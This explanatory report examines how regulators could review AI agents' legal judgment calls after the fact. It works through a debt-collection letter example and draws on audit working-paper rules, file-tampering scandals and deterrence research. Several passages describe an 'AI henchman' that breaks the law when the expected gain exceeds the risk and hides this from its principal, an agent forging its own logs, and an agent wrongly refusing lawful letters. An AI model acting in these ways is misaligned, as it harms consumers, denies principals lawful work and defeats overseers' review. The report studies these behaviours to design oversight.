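# Recordkeeping and after-the-fact review of AI agents' legal judgment calls

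## What a legal judgment call by an AI agent is, and why anyone would review it later

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, making payments or filing forms, without a person approving each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Lawyers also use this word for the client or employer of a human agent. Two other parties matter when something goes wrong: the developer, the company that builds the model, and the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The deployer is often also the principal, but if a bank gives its customers an agent that acts for each of them, the bank is the deployer and each customer is a principal.

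A legal judgment call is a decision to act, refuse or ask a person that depends on an uncertain question of what the law requires. The law itself may be unclear, or it may be unclear how the law applies to the facts. Most of what an AI agent does raises no serious legal question, so it makes such calls only occasionally. Accountants and lawyers make them daily, and hardly anyone outside the firm sees them at the time. Inspectors judge an auditor's calls later, if at all, from the working papers. After-the-fact review of AI agents would work similarly, with a regulator, court or auditor examining a decision once the agent has acted on it.

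The reviewer needs a file to examine, which is everything the deployer keeps about one decision, including the log, the agent's statement of reasons, and the facts and legal sources the agent used. A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of events: the inputs the agent received, the tools it called, the outputs it produced and the approvals people gave. A statement of reasons is the agent's own account of why it decided as it did. The log deserves more trust than the statement because ordinary software writes the log as events happen, while the agent writes the statement and nothing guarantees that the statement is accurate.

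### A letter threatening to sue

Suppose a US debt collection firm uses an AI agent for its correspondence. A consumer stopped repaying a loan seven years ago. She sent $50 six months ago and nothing since. The firm instructs the agent to send her a letter threatening to sue for the balance. Is the letter lawful?

The answer starts with the limitation period, the time within which a creditor must sue. State law usually sets this period, which is three to six years for most debts and up to 15 for a few, according to the background section of *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2020), a proposal by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the federal debt collection rules. Once the period expires, the debt is time-barred. In most states the consumer still owes it, and a collector may still write or call to ask for payment. Under section 1006.26 of Regulation F, however,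 a collector "must not bring or threaten to bring a legal action" to collect it. That wording was adopted in 2021 and was still current in July 2026, according to *Collection of time-barred debts* (2021) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules.

An honest mistake does not help the collector much. In 2019 the CFPB proposed a narrower ban, covering only debts that the collector knew or should have known were time-barred, but the final text has no such condition. The CFPB concluded in its advisory opinion *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (Regulation F); Time-Barred Debt* (2023) that the ban applies even to a collector who neither knows nor should know that the period has run out.

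Seven years is longer than most states allow, so in those states the letter is lawful only if the $50 restarted the limitation period. States differ on whether a payment does this. Under Michigan law, a partial payment on a time-barred debt restarts the period, as the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit noted in 2015 in *Buchanan v Northland Grp*. In New York, the period for most consumer credit is three years, and a payment made after it expires does not revive the debt, under *Certain actions arising out of consumer credit transactions*, a provision published by the New York State Senate. The Texas Legislature passed a similar rule in 2019 for debt buyers, which are firms that buy old debts at a discount.

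Where the consumer lives may not settle which of these rules applies. Consumer Finance Monitor describes a case in which a federal court in Maryland applied Delaware law to a part payment because the credit agreement named Delaware. The consumer's reasons for paying can matter too. In a 2024 contract case published by the New York Courts, an appeal court applied an older common-law rule that a part payment counts only if the circumstances imply a promise to pay the rest. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, calls computing the period for credit card debts "surprisingly complicated", partly because lawyers dispute when it begins. The agent therefore needs the contract and the payment history as well as the statutes.

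Even with all of that, the law itself may be unsettled. Section 37-1-16 of the New Mexico Statutes, *Revival of causes of action* (2021), revives a contract claim on "any partial or installment payment". An agent that read only this provision would send the letter. But sales of goods, including cars, fall under a separate commercial code with its own four-year limit, and a company named Autovest sued several car buyers after those four years had passed. The law firm Hudson Cook describes both sides' arguments in *The Perils of Attempting to Collect Time Barred Debt*. Autovest argued that the commercial code does not change existing law on extending time limits, so the revival rule applies to these sales too. The buyers replied that the general statute, including its revival rule, by its own terms does not apply where another statute sets a different limit.

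The buyers won in the Court of Appeals and again in the state's Supreme Court, in a 2024 decision that the Texas Bankers Association summarises in *Can the Statute of Limitations for Breach of Contract Actions be Revived?* The justices wrote that ruling otherwise would permit "forever-revival of claims" whenever a debtor paid any minimal amount, as the Los Alamos Daily Post reported in *New Mexico Supreme Court Resolves Dispute Over 'Zombie Debt'*. An agent that refused to send such a letter while the dispute was open would have acted on the reading that won, but one that sent it would have acted on a reading that a collector was arguing all the way to the state's highest court.

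The agent in the example has three courses, and each can turn out well or badly.

| The agent's decision | If the $50 restarted the period | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Send the letter | Lawful, provided the letter meets the other collection rules | A breach of Regulation F |
| Refuse | The firm loses the use of a lawful remedy | Correct |
| Ask a person | Delay and staff time, then a lawful letter if the person judges correctly | Delay and staff time, then no letter if the person judges correctly |

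A wrong refusal is also an error. The firm holds an enforceable claim, the new period is already running, and an agent that keeps refusing will eventually let that period expire. JD Supra's *Strict Liability for Debt Collectors*, a practitioner's note, advises collectors who are uncertain about the period not to threaten suit. That is sensible for a firm that fears a penalty, but an agent that followed it for every doubtful account would stop an unknown number of lawful letters along with the unlawful ones.

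The agent cannot avoid the question by softening the letter, and deciding how mild the letter must be is another judgment call. The agent may ask for payment without mentioning a lawsuit, but NCLC points out that a threat need not be explicit to break the rule. The letter in *Buchanan* only offered a settlement. It did not mention that the period had expired or that a part payment could restart it, and the consumer sued, claiming that the offer falsely implied an enforceable debt.

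### The law-following AI proposal

In *Law-Following AI*, a *Fordham Law Review* article, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest answer so far to what an agent should do when its principal wants the letter sent and the law forbids it. They argue for law-following AI, meaning agents designed to refuse illegal instructions and illegal means even when the principal wants them. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and treats the law as a set of risks to manage. A henchman often obeys the law, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. In the debt collection firm, it would weigh the money against the chance that the consumer complains, and it would send an unlawful letter whenever the expected gain outweighed the risk.

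O'Keefe and colleagues think language models can already read and reason about legal texts with some reliability, so programmers don't need to translate particular statutes into code, the approach earlier writers mostly imagined. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without granting them rights, and to require developers or others to build agents that meet those duties. They prefer law to ethics as the standard because people largely agree on where to find the law and courts exist to settle disputes about it.

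The proposal is narrower than its name suggests. It focuses mainly on central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and a federal rule about debt letters is less central. It treats the case as strongest where agents exercise government power and leaves open when private firms should face the same requirement. Its definition of an AI agent also covers only systems that match human experts at anything a person can do on a computer, though it acknowledges that a statute would need a broader definition.

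O'Keefe and colleagues list several ways to punish the people behind AI agents that break the law, including negligence claims, civil fines and strict liability for the principal. They expect such sanctions to play an important role but are reluctant to rely on them where the stakes are high. Lawless behaviour may be difficult or costly to detect, more so as agents become better at deception. A claimant may struggle to prove causation. A company with too few assets to pay a judgment has little reason to fear one. Governments and their officials enjoy immunities that make lawsuits against them a weak incentive.

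Better records would make it easier to detect violations and prove causation, but they would not help when a company cannot pay damages or an official cannot be sued. The case for keeping records is therefore strongest for solvent private deployers. This is also the group for which O'Keefe and colleagues are least sure that law-following design should be compulsory.

Scholars disagree about how far liability can improve the conduct of those private deployers. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025, and Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records their views. Some participants thought that the rules making employers liable for their employees' wrongs could be adapted to give private firms adequate incentives. Others replied that insurers will pay many of the claims, so liability improves conduct only if insurers can price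 the risk or reduce it, and that cyber insurance seems not to have made its customers more secure. Few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters government employees.

O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI henchmen could have erasable memory, which would leave investigators less evidence. As an everyday parallel, they note that OpenAI deletes ChatGPT's "temporary chats" from its records after thirty days. A henchman might also hide its lawbreaking from its own principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. A human clerk who sent a thousand unlawful letters would remember some of them, and a prosecutor could offer the clerk a deal to testify. With an AI agent there may be no such witness, and whether any record survives depends on what the developer and deployer chose to keep.

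### Checking before deployment and reviewing afterwards

For high-stakes uses, O'Keefe and colleagues would rather check an agent before it is deployed. An evaluator would test whether the agent follows the law, and the deployer would get permission to use it only if it reached a minimum score. For private firms, they also consider lighter duties, such as requiring developers to disclose which laws their agents are instructed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

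A test of this kind measures how an agent tends to behave across many prepared cases, while later review examines one decision and its actual facts. Testing has an advantage where harm is hard to undo, since a reviewer who finds an unlawful letter a year later is too late to keep it from frightening the consumer. But testers need to know the right answer in advance. For a New York credit card debt that expired before the payment arrived, they do, and an agent that threatens to sue fails. For a New Mexico car loan before 2024, there was no agreed answer. Testers could have checked whether the agent noticed the conflict between the two statutes, and perhaps whether it asked a person, but not whether its final reading was correct.

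An agent could pass every test and still make calls that can only be judged right or wrong later. More capable agents will find the relevant provisions more often, but even they can't know for certain what a divided court will decide next year. Sending every doubtful case to a human lawyer would avoid some errors. O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent should probably consult lawyers in some situations, but that doing so on every legal question would dramatically reduce its efficiency. They also doubt that agents should be barred from every action they predict may be unlawful, and they expect even law-following agents to break the law occasionally. Once a designer allows some legal risk, somebody has to look at particular cases and decide whether the agent took too much.

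The four authors ask, but do not answer, how that reviewer could tell whether an agent made a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable reading of the law or was "merely offering a defense or rationalization". They consider two ways an agent might reason. It could rely on its own best reading of the legal materials, but it might then reach and act on radically unorthodox conclusions. Or it could predict how a court would rule, ignoring any chance to bribe the judge or hide evidence. Prediction ties the agent to an accepted authority, but some legal questions, particularly those about laws that bind only the executive branch, are unlikely ever to reach a court.

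Neither method removes the difficulty. Suppose the agent in the example sent its letter in New Mexico while the car-loan dispute was open, and its statement of reasons cites the revival provision and concludes that the $50 restarted the limitations period. One agent might write that statement after reading both statutes and finding Autovest's argument the better one. Another might start from the firm's instruction to send the letter, search for a provision that supports sending it, and stop at the first hit. Their statements could be identical, but the first agent's log might show that it had opened the section that gives other statutes priority over the revival rule, while the second's might show only a single search.

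## How auditors, lawyers and tax preparers are judged from their files

An inspector reading an audit file faces the same problem as the reviewer of those two agents, because an auditor can also start from the conclusion and look for something to cite. US audit regulators have worked on this problem for more than twenty years, and their rules on what a file must contain are unusually detailed.

An auditor examines a company's financial statements and publishes an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and its accounts turned out to be false, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of US-listed companies and inspects their work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, supervises the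 board and approves its budget.

### What an audit file must hold

The rules on working papers are in the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, whose latest version takes effect on 15 December 2026. Its main test is whether the file contains enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. That auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. In an appendix to the original standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004), the board explained that it had borrowed the test from government auditing, where officials had long reviewed audits in which they took no part.

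For the debt letter, the equivalent reader would be a collections lawyer who had never seen the account. She should be able to find the contract, the $50 payment and both statutes in the file, and follow the reasoning from them to the conclusion that the firm could still sue.

The more judgment a task takes, the more the auditor has to write down. Even for routine checks, the auditor must record enough detail for someone else to repeat them. If the auditor tested a sample of invoices, the file can name the sales journal, the starting invoice and the interval (every 40th invoice from number 452, in the standard's example), so that an inspector can pull the same invoices. A checklist with initials beside each step is generally not enough by itself, because the PCAOB treats it as limited evidence that anyone carried out the steps.

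The auditor must also keep information that contradicts the final conclusion on any significant matter and record how the team dealt with it. A team member who disagrees with the outcome should say so in the file. Under this rule, an agent that had read the section giving other statutes priority could not leave it out when citing New Mexico's revival provision.

The rule has gaps. Auditors may leave out an apparent contradiction that later proved to rest on wrong or incomplete information, and they may generally discard superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. This lets them decide for themselves which contradictions were real. An auditor who never looked for contrary evidence also has none to record, so auditors who searched properly have the most to document.

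The board accepted some of these gaps to keep the work manageable. Some commenters on its draft argued that requiring a record of every conversation and passing conclusion would make the documentation longer without improving it. The final standard requires a documented conclusion for each procedure, but not the reasoning that led to it.

### Closing the file

Auditors must complete all their work by the day they release the report. The team then has 14 days to assemble the final file, down from 45. The shorter limit takes effect in two stages. Firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 listed companies in 2024 must meet it for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and all other firms must meet it for years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For clients whose financial year is the calendar year, the new deadline first applied to the larger firms in early 2026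 and will first apply to the others in early 2027.

The board gave its reasons for a shorter period in a filing published by the SEC, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). Electronic tools let auditors assemble a file faster than they could on paper, so inspectors can start sooner. A shorter period also leaves less opportunity to alter the papers improperly.

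Once the file closes, nobody may delete anything from it. Auditors may add material, but they must record the date, the preparer's name and the reason for each addition. The PCAOB expects late additions to be weaker evidence, because memories fade and staff leave. The firm must keep the file for seven years from the release of the report.

The board first proposed to copy a California rule under which missing documentation creates a presumption that the auditor did not do the work. Auditors could have rebutted the presumption, but commenters feared that courts elsewhere would adopt it as a rule of evidence, so the board dropped that wording. It kept most of the effect by requiring an auditor whose file has a gap to demonstrate, with persuasive other evidence, that the team did the work. The auditor can use an oral explanation to clarify a written record, but not to replace one.

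### How inspectors choose and read files

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) illustrates the method. Inspectors chose 64 of Deloitte's audits. They picked 48 because the audit or the client looked risky, drew 12 at random, and left four to a team that studies particular topics, such as work the firm sends to offshore service centres. They read only parts of each file, usually the difficult parts, and looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits.

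Inspectors have the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but no direct access to the company's managers or books, so they often can't say whether the financial statements were wrong. Their most serious published finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Inspectors made this finding about three of Deloitte's 64 audits. In one, the firm had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices the client used to record revenue for certain business units. None of the three inspections led to a correction of the client's accounts or the auditor's opinion.

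A reviewer of AI agents would often reach a finding of this kind. She might conclude that the file did not support a threat to sue without knowing whether the debt was enforceable.

The PCAOB warns that the audits it inspects do not represent a firm's audits as a whole, because most are selected based on risk. The randomly selected audits are better evidence about the whole, but there are few of them. In 2024 and 2025 together, inspectors selected 24 Deloitte audits at random and reported no Part I.A deficiency in any. If one in ten of the firm's audits had such a deficiency, a random sample of 24 would still include none of them about 8% of the time.

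### A sudden fall in deficiencies

In 2025, PCAOB inspectors reviewed portions of 780 audits at 143 firms. The share with a Part I.A deficiency fell from 38% the year before to 23% (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Companies audited by the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) are worth about 80% of the US stock market, and the four firms' combined deficiency rate fell to 8%.

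| Type of firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US | 20% | 8% |
| Six US global network firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Large firms still differ widely. Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, reported rates of 5% each for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, compared with 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the two global network firms outside the Big Four.

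In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for twelve years, doubts that the Big Four improved this much. He calculates that their rate would have been 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in three inspection years. Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's latest fall at 1 in 14,000, which he had an AI model compute and then checked himself.

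Kramer suspects an alternative explanation, that the regulator has become softer. A firm has 30 days to contest a draft report with the board and may then ask the SEC to review the final one. The board dated all four Big Four reports the same day in 2025 but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, which would fit with some firms having contested their findings. Kramer admits this is speculation, and the law keeps the exchanges between firms and inspectors secret.

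Kramer's odds rule out chance in the selection of audits, but they don't show whether audits got better or inspectors became more lenient. The PCAOB itself cautions that results may not be comparable from year to year, because it inspects a different mix of audits each time. The figures for smaller firms, published a month after he wrote, also complicate his account. Rates fell steeply at US firms with little or no political influence, so favours to the Big Four can't be the whole explanation. General leniency or general improvement could be. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, has said that the board is still trying to identify the causes.

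In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the audit regulator, the PCAOB, as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 new SEC and PCAOB actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58, and a 66% drop in monetary sanctions. The PCAOB completed 28 audit cases that year before its chair left in July and five under her acting successor, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026).

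Logothetis wants inspectors to rely more on firms' internal assessments when choosing which clients and accounts to examine, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said this could let the board inspect more audits. It would also give firms some influence over where inspectors look.

A published deficiency rate depends on the inspectors as much as on the files. Anyone who set up inspections of AI agents would face the same problem, and could check for it by giving inspectors test files with known faults each year.

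### Whether inspection improves audits

Deficiency rates can't show whether inspection works, so researchers have looked for other evidence. Foreign companies listed in the US need auditors registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, refused to let the board's inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors in those countries with foreign auditors the board could inspect.

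Auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections warned more often that a client might not survive than auditors in countries that did not. They also reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups did not differ in this way before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the results merely reflect differences between countries, though governments did not choose at random whether to admit inspectors. The study compared auditors by whether they could be inspected, so part of the effect may come from knowing that an inspector could arrive. China did not give the PCAOB access until 2022, years after the study's period.

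In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) studied how audit firms respond to inspectors' criticism. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of these controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions on the controls. It issued more of these opinions to clients whose accounts contained misstatements, which suggests that it had become better at finding problems and not just more cautious. Audit fees also rose.

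Both studies measure audit quality indirectly and cover a period when the board was expanding its inspections. Still, they are reasonable evidence that reading a small share of files can change how auditors handle the rest.

### How auditors have defeated the system

In October 2001, with an SEC inquiry approaching, managers at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, reminded the Enron team to follow the firm's document retention policy, which called for staff to destroy drafts and notes that the final file did not need. Staff shredded paper and deleted emails for weeks, until 9 November, the day after the SEC served the firm with a subpoena.

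A jury convicted Arthur Andersen in 2002 of persuading its staff to destroy documents to keep them from an official proceeding. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v United States* (2005) because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had already stopped auditing public companies.

Congress had already passed section 802 of Sarbanes-Oxley before that ruling. It made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy, alter or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, including one the person only expects. The offence is not limited to auditors, so it could cover an employee of the debt collection firm who wiped an agent's log because the CFPB might ask for it. The same section made it a separate crime for auditors to wilfully discard their working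 papers within five years.

The SEC's rule under section 802 requires auditors to keep certain records they create, including emails and memos that contain conclusions. AS 1215 requires them to create records, as the PCAOB pointed out when it adopted the standard. Either rule would be weak alone, because a firm that only had to keep its records could protect itself by writing little down, and one that only had to document its work could later shred the file.

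Rewriting a file is harder to notice than shredding one. In late 2001, as regulators increased their scrutiny of NextCard, an online credit card company, an Ernst & Young partner named Thomas Trauger had the audit team's working papers altered. The altered papers made it look as though the auditors had understood NextCard's bad loans all along. He pleaded guilty and received a one-year prison sentence in 2005. In 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million in a case involving false audit reports, altered working papers and false testimony to investigators.

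KPMG had done poorly in PCAOB inspections, and between 2015 and 2017 it obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect from current and former PCAOB staff. Senior KPMG staff then had some of the files for those audits reviewed and revised after the firm had issued its audit reports. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle the matter, along with charges that its auditors had cheated on internal training exams. A shorter deadline for closing files leaves less time for such revisions, but it doesn't stop inspection lists from leaking, and a firm that knows which files will be inspected can prepare those few carefully and hide the condition of the rest.

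### Lawyers, tax preparers and banks

Few other professionals work under rules as demanding as the auditor's. No general rule requires American lawyers to record why they gave particular advice. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states follow closely, require written records of some matters, such as a client's consent to a conflict of interest, and detailed accounts of client money. New Jersey picks law firms at random and audits those accounts. For nearly everything else, an outsider reads the file only after somebody complains or sues.

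A complaint-based system catches lawyers who miss deadlines, because the client suffers and knows whom to blame. It is much worse at catching lawyers who help a satisfied client break the law, because the client has no reason to complain and the victim never sees the file. For the same reason, complaints from principals would rarely expose an AI henchman, such as an agent that helped the debt collector break the law.

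Paid tax preparers have a narrower duty and much less discretion. When a client claims any of several tax credits, such as the earned income credit for low-paid workers, or files as head of household, the preparer must complete Form 8867, a due-diligence checklist filed with the return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For three years, the preparer must also keep the form, the worksheets and a record of where the information came from. The penalty is $500 for each failure, adjusted for inflation, and one return can lead to four penalties.

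Completing the form is not enough to satisfy the rules. If the client's information seems wrong, inconsistent or incomplete, the preparer must ask further questions and write down the questions and answers at the time. The Treasury's regulation gives the example of a 22-year-old client who claims two sons aged 10 and 11. A preparer who copies those ages onto the return without asking about the relationship has not met this requirement. An individual preparer can avoid the penalty for an isolated, accidental failure by showing that the office has sound procedures and routinely follows them.

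A similar form would suit the debt letter well. It could have fields for the date of the last payment, the state whose law governs the contract and that state's rule on part payments, and it could require a further check if the answers conflict. But whoever drafts the form has to know beforehand which questions matter. A form drafted before anyone noticed the conflict between New Mexico's two statutes would not have included a question about it, and an agent could have completed every line and still missed it.

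Banks have to judge whether a customer's behaviour is suspicious enough to report. A US bank that detects a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more generally has 30 days to file a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and must keep the supporting documents for five years. Most alerts end with a decision not to file. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators said that banks are not required or expected to document that decision. A bank that chooses to document it can usually keep the record short.

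Similarly, the regulators' examination manual tells examiners to look at whether the bank has a sound process for deciding, and not to criticise a single failure to report unless it is significant or shows bad faith. This saves banks a great deal of writing about harmless transactions. It also means that when a bank wrongly fails to report, there may be no record of why.

The banking rule, if applied to the debt collection agent, would require a file for the kind of decision the regulator wants to see and little record of the other kind. If only letters that threaten suit needed a file, nobody could later find out how many lawful letters the agent had refused to send, or whether it had refused them for bad reasons.

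### Which parts depend on the professional being human

The outsider's test, the duty to keep contrary material and the ban on deletion would carry over to AI agents with little change, because they are rules about a file and do not depend on who or what produced it. Other parts of these systems work only because a person produced the file.

Trauger lost his career and his freedom. An audit partner who signs an opinion risks a licence that took years to earn, so even rare inspections have some deterrent effect. An AI agent has no licence or freedom to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the deployer, the developer or an employee. Whether the penalty improves the agent's conduct depends on how they respond.

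Colleagues can also expose misconduct. Andersen's shredding and Trauger's rewriting needed several people's help, and each helper was a possible witness. KPMG learned of the leaked lists from someone inside the firm, and then told the regulators. But one administrator with access to an agent's records may be able to change thousands of files alone. A language model can write a convincing replacement for each file in seconds, a task that would take an audit team weeks. A 14-day window makes forgery difficult for people but gives a model ample time, so an agent's log would need to close almost as soon as the agent acts.

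AS 1215 lets an auditor explain an unclear work paper orally, since the auditor was there and may remember. When a reviewer asks an AI agent about a letter it sent last year, the model composes a new answer from whatever records it can see. It may have no memory of the decision, and the deployer may have replaced the model since then. The answer might help a reader understand the file, but it would not be testimony about what happened.

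The audit board let firms discard drafts and leave interim conclusions out of their files largely because people's time is expensive. That reason is much weaker for agents, because software can keep every search and draft at little cost, although somebody still has to find the important entries among the rest.

Sampling may work better for AI agents. Two audit teams at the same firm can differ greatly in skill and honesty, so a good file from one is weak evidence about the other. If the same model writes a thousand debt letters under the same instructions, a misreading of New Mexico law in one letter will probably recur wherever the facts are the same. An inspector who finds the error can search for the other accounts with a late payment and a car loan. This inference fails if the deployer changed the model or its instructions between letters, so each file would have to record which versions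 of both were used.

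## Deterring violations that inspectors rarely see

The debt collection firm might send a million letters in a year, and a regulator might read a few hundred of the files. Whether that review deters violations depends on how much the firm stands to lose when a file shows one. Economists have a standard way of working this out.

### Becker's argument

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. He meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as burglary. In its simplest form the argument runs:

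1. Before acting, the violator weighs the gain against the sanction that may follow.
2. The violator discounts the sanction by the chance of detection and punishment, so a 1% chance of losing $100,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $1,000.
3. The violator is able to pay the sanction.
4. The threat therefore deters the violation if the chance of detection, multiplied by the sanction, exceeds the gain.

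Suppose an unlawful act brings in $1,000 and the chance of detection and punishment is 1%. The sanction has to exceed $100,000, because 1% of $100,000 is $1,000. At a 10% chance, anything above $10,000 would do. At 0.1%, the sanction would have to pass $1 million. (This assumes that the violator keeps the $1,000 either way. If the authorities also take it back, the fine only has to exceed $99,000.)

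The chance of a penalty in this calculation is smaller than the share of files that inspectors read, because they must also notice the fault and prove it well enough to impose a penalty. If inspectors read 1% of files, notice half the faults in them and penalise 40% of the faults they notice, the chance is 0.2%, and the sanction for a $1,000 violation has to exceed $500,000.

Becker concluded that if violators care only about the average outcome, society loses least by cutting the chance of detection almost to zero and raising the fine to match. A fine transfers money and costs society little beyond the expense of collecting it, while inspectors and courts cost more as they pursue more violations. He noted that some countries had tended toward this approach in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they caught few criminals but punished them severely.

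Very large sanctions have drawbacks. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when penalties are that severe. A firm that already faces ruin over one unlawful letter also loses nothing more by sending a thousand or deleting the log.

American debt collection law falls far short of the figures in the example. Under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a consumer who sues alone can recover her losses, up to $1,000 in additional damages, and her legal costs. Suppose an unlawful threat to sue brings the firm $40 on average, one recipient in 500 sues and wins, and each such case costs the firm $11,000, including both sides' legal fees. The expected cost is $22 a letter, so the threat is still profitable. Consumers can sue together in a class action, but the Act limits the additional damages for the class to $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is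 less. A regulator can seek larger penalties, but it first has to find the letters.

### Firms with too little to lose

The third premise fails for any firm whose assets are smaller than the sanction. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm with $20,000 in assets treats any larger fine as a $20,000 fine. At a 1% chance of detection, its expected loss is at most $200, so no sanction will deter it from a violation worth $1,000. Deterring that violation requires a chance of detection above 5%.

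Shavell showed that firms able to pay for only part of the damage they cause take too little care and have less reason to buy liability insurance, since it would partly cover losses they would never bear. Taking reasonable care can still be worth the expense to such a firm under a negligence rule, because it then escapes liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it would be liable however careful it was.

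An agent needs no office and few staff, so its owner can easily put it in a company with almost no assets. A regulator could require the company to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance before it deploys the agent. Otherwise the regulator has to rely on finding more of the violations.

### Detection deters more than severity

In Becker's calculation, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the sanction. Research on crime suggests that the chance matters more. The criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, a review written for economists, found at most a modest effect from lengthening prison sentences that are already long. Nagin, in a later chapter also called *Deterrence*, picked out five studies of the threat of prison that he considered convincing:

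- In a randomised trial, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski found that people who owed court fines paid up when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time.
- Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction can bring 25 years or more. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among similar people with one. The extra prison time probably cost far more than the avoided crimes.
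- Raphael and Ludwig found no apparent effect on gun homicides when federal prosecutors in Richmond, Virginia, began seeking much longer sentences for gun crimes.
- Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden fall in offending in Florida at age 18, when adult penalties begin, and found almost none.
- Hjalmarsson found that young men who reached the adult age raised their own estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but reported no clear change in their behaviour.

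Nagin concludes that a sanction needs to be unpleasant enough to matter, but that making it harsher beyond that point deters little more. He attributes deterrence mainly to the certainty of apprehension, which he distinguishes from the certainty of punishment. Someone who is arrested can lose a job and the respect of friends whatever a court does later.

Becker argued instead that offenders who respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity must enjoy risk, because a cautious person would fear a small chance of disaster more than a larger chance of a modest loss. Both explanations fit the data but have different implications for a company. A cautious firm might respond strongly to a rare and enormous fine, while a firm that worries about its customers and its licence might respond to detection even if the fine is small.

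Companies may also calculate more carefully than car thieves do, so this evidence applies to them only loosely. The more closely matched studies of PCAOB inspections also suggest that the prospect of inspection changes how professionals work.

### The Danish tax experiment

The best evidence on how detection affects compliance comes from income tax, where most people never meet an inspector. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that the chance was 50%. A comparison group got no letter.

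Evasion depended mostly on whether someone other than the taxpayer had reported the income to the tax authority. Danish employers report wages and banks report interest directly to the authority. The audits found an evasion rate of about 0.3% for income that others had reported, according to the 2010 working-paper version of the study, and about 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported, such as small-business earnings. Because others reported about 95% of all income, overall evasion was only about 2%, and most of it came from the remaining 5% of income.

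Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income, and the letters had a stronger effect when they warned that an audit was certain. Neither changed how much people declared of the income that others had already reported, because there was hardly any evasion of that kind to prevent.

People with business income may differ from employees in honesty as well as opportunity, so the gap between 0.3% and 37% can't be attributed to reporting alone. The letter results avoid this problem because recipients were chosen at random. The audits also missed anything that left no trace, such as some cash payments, so the true rate for self-reported income was probably higher.

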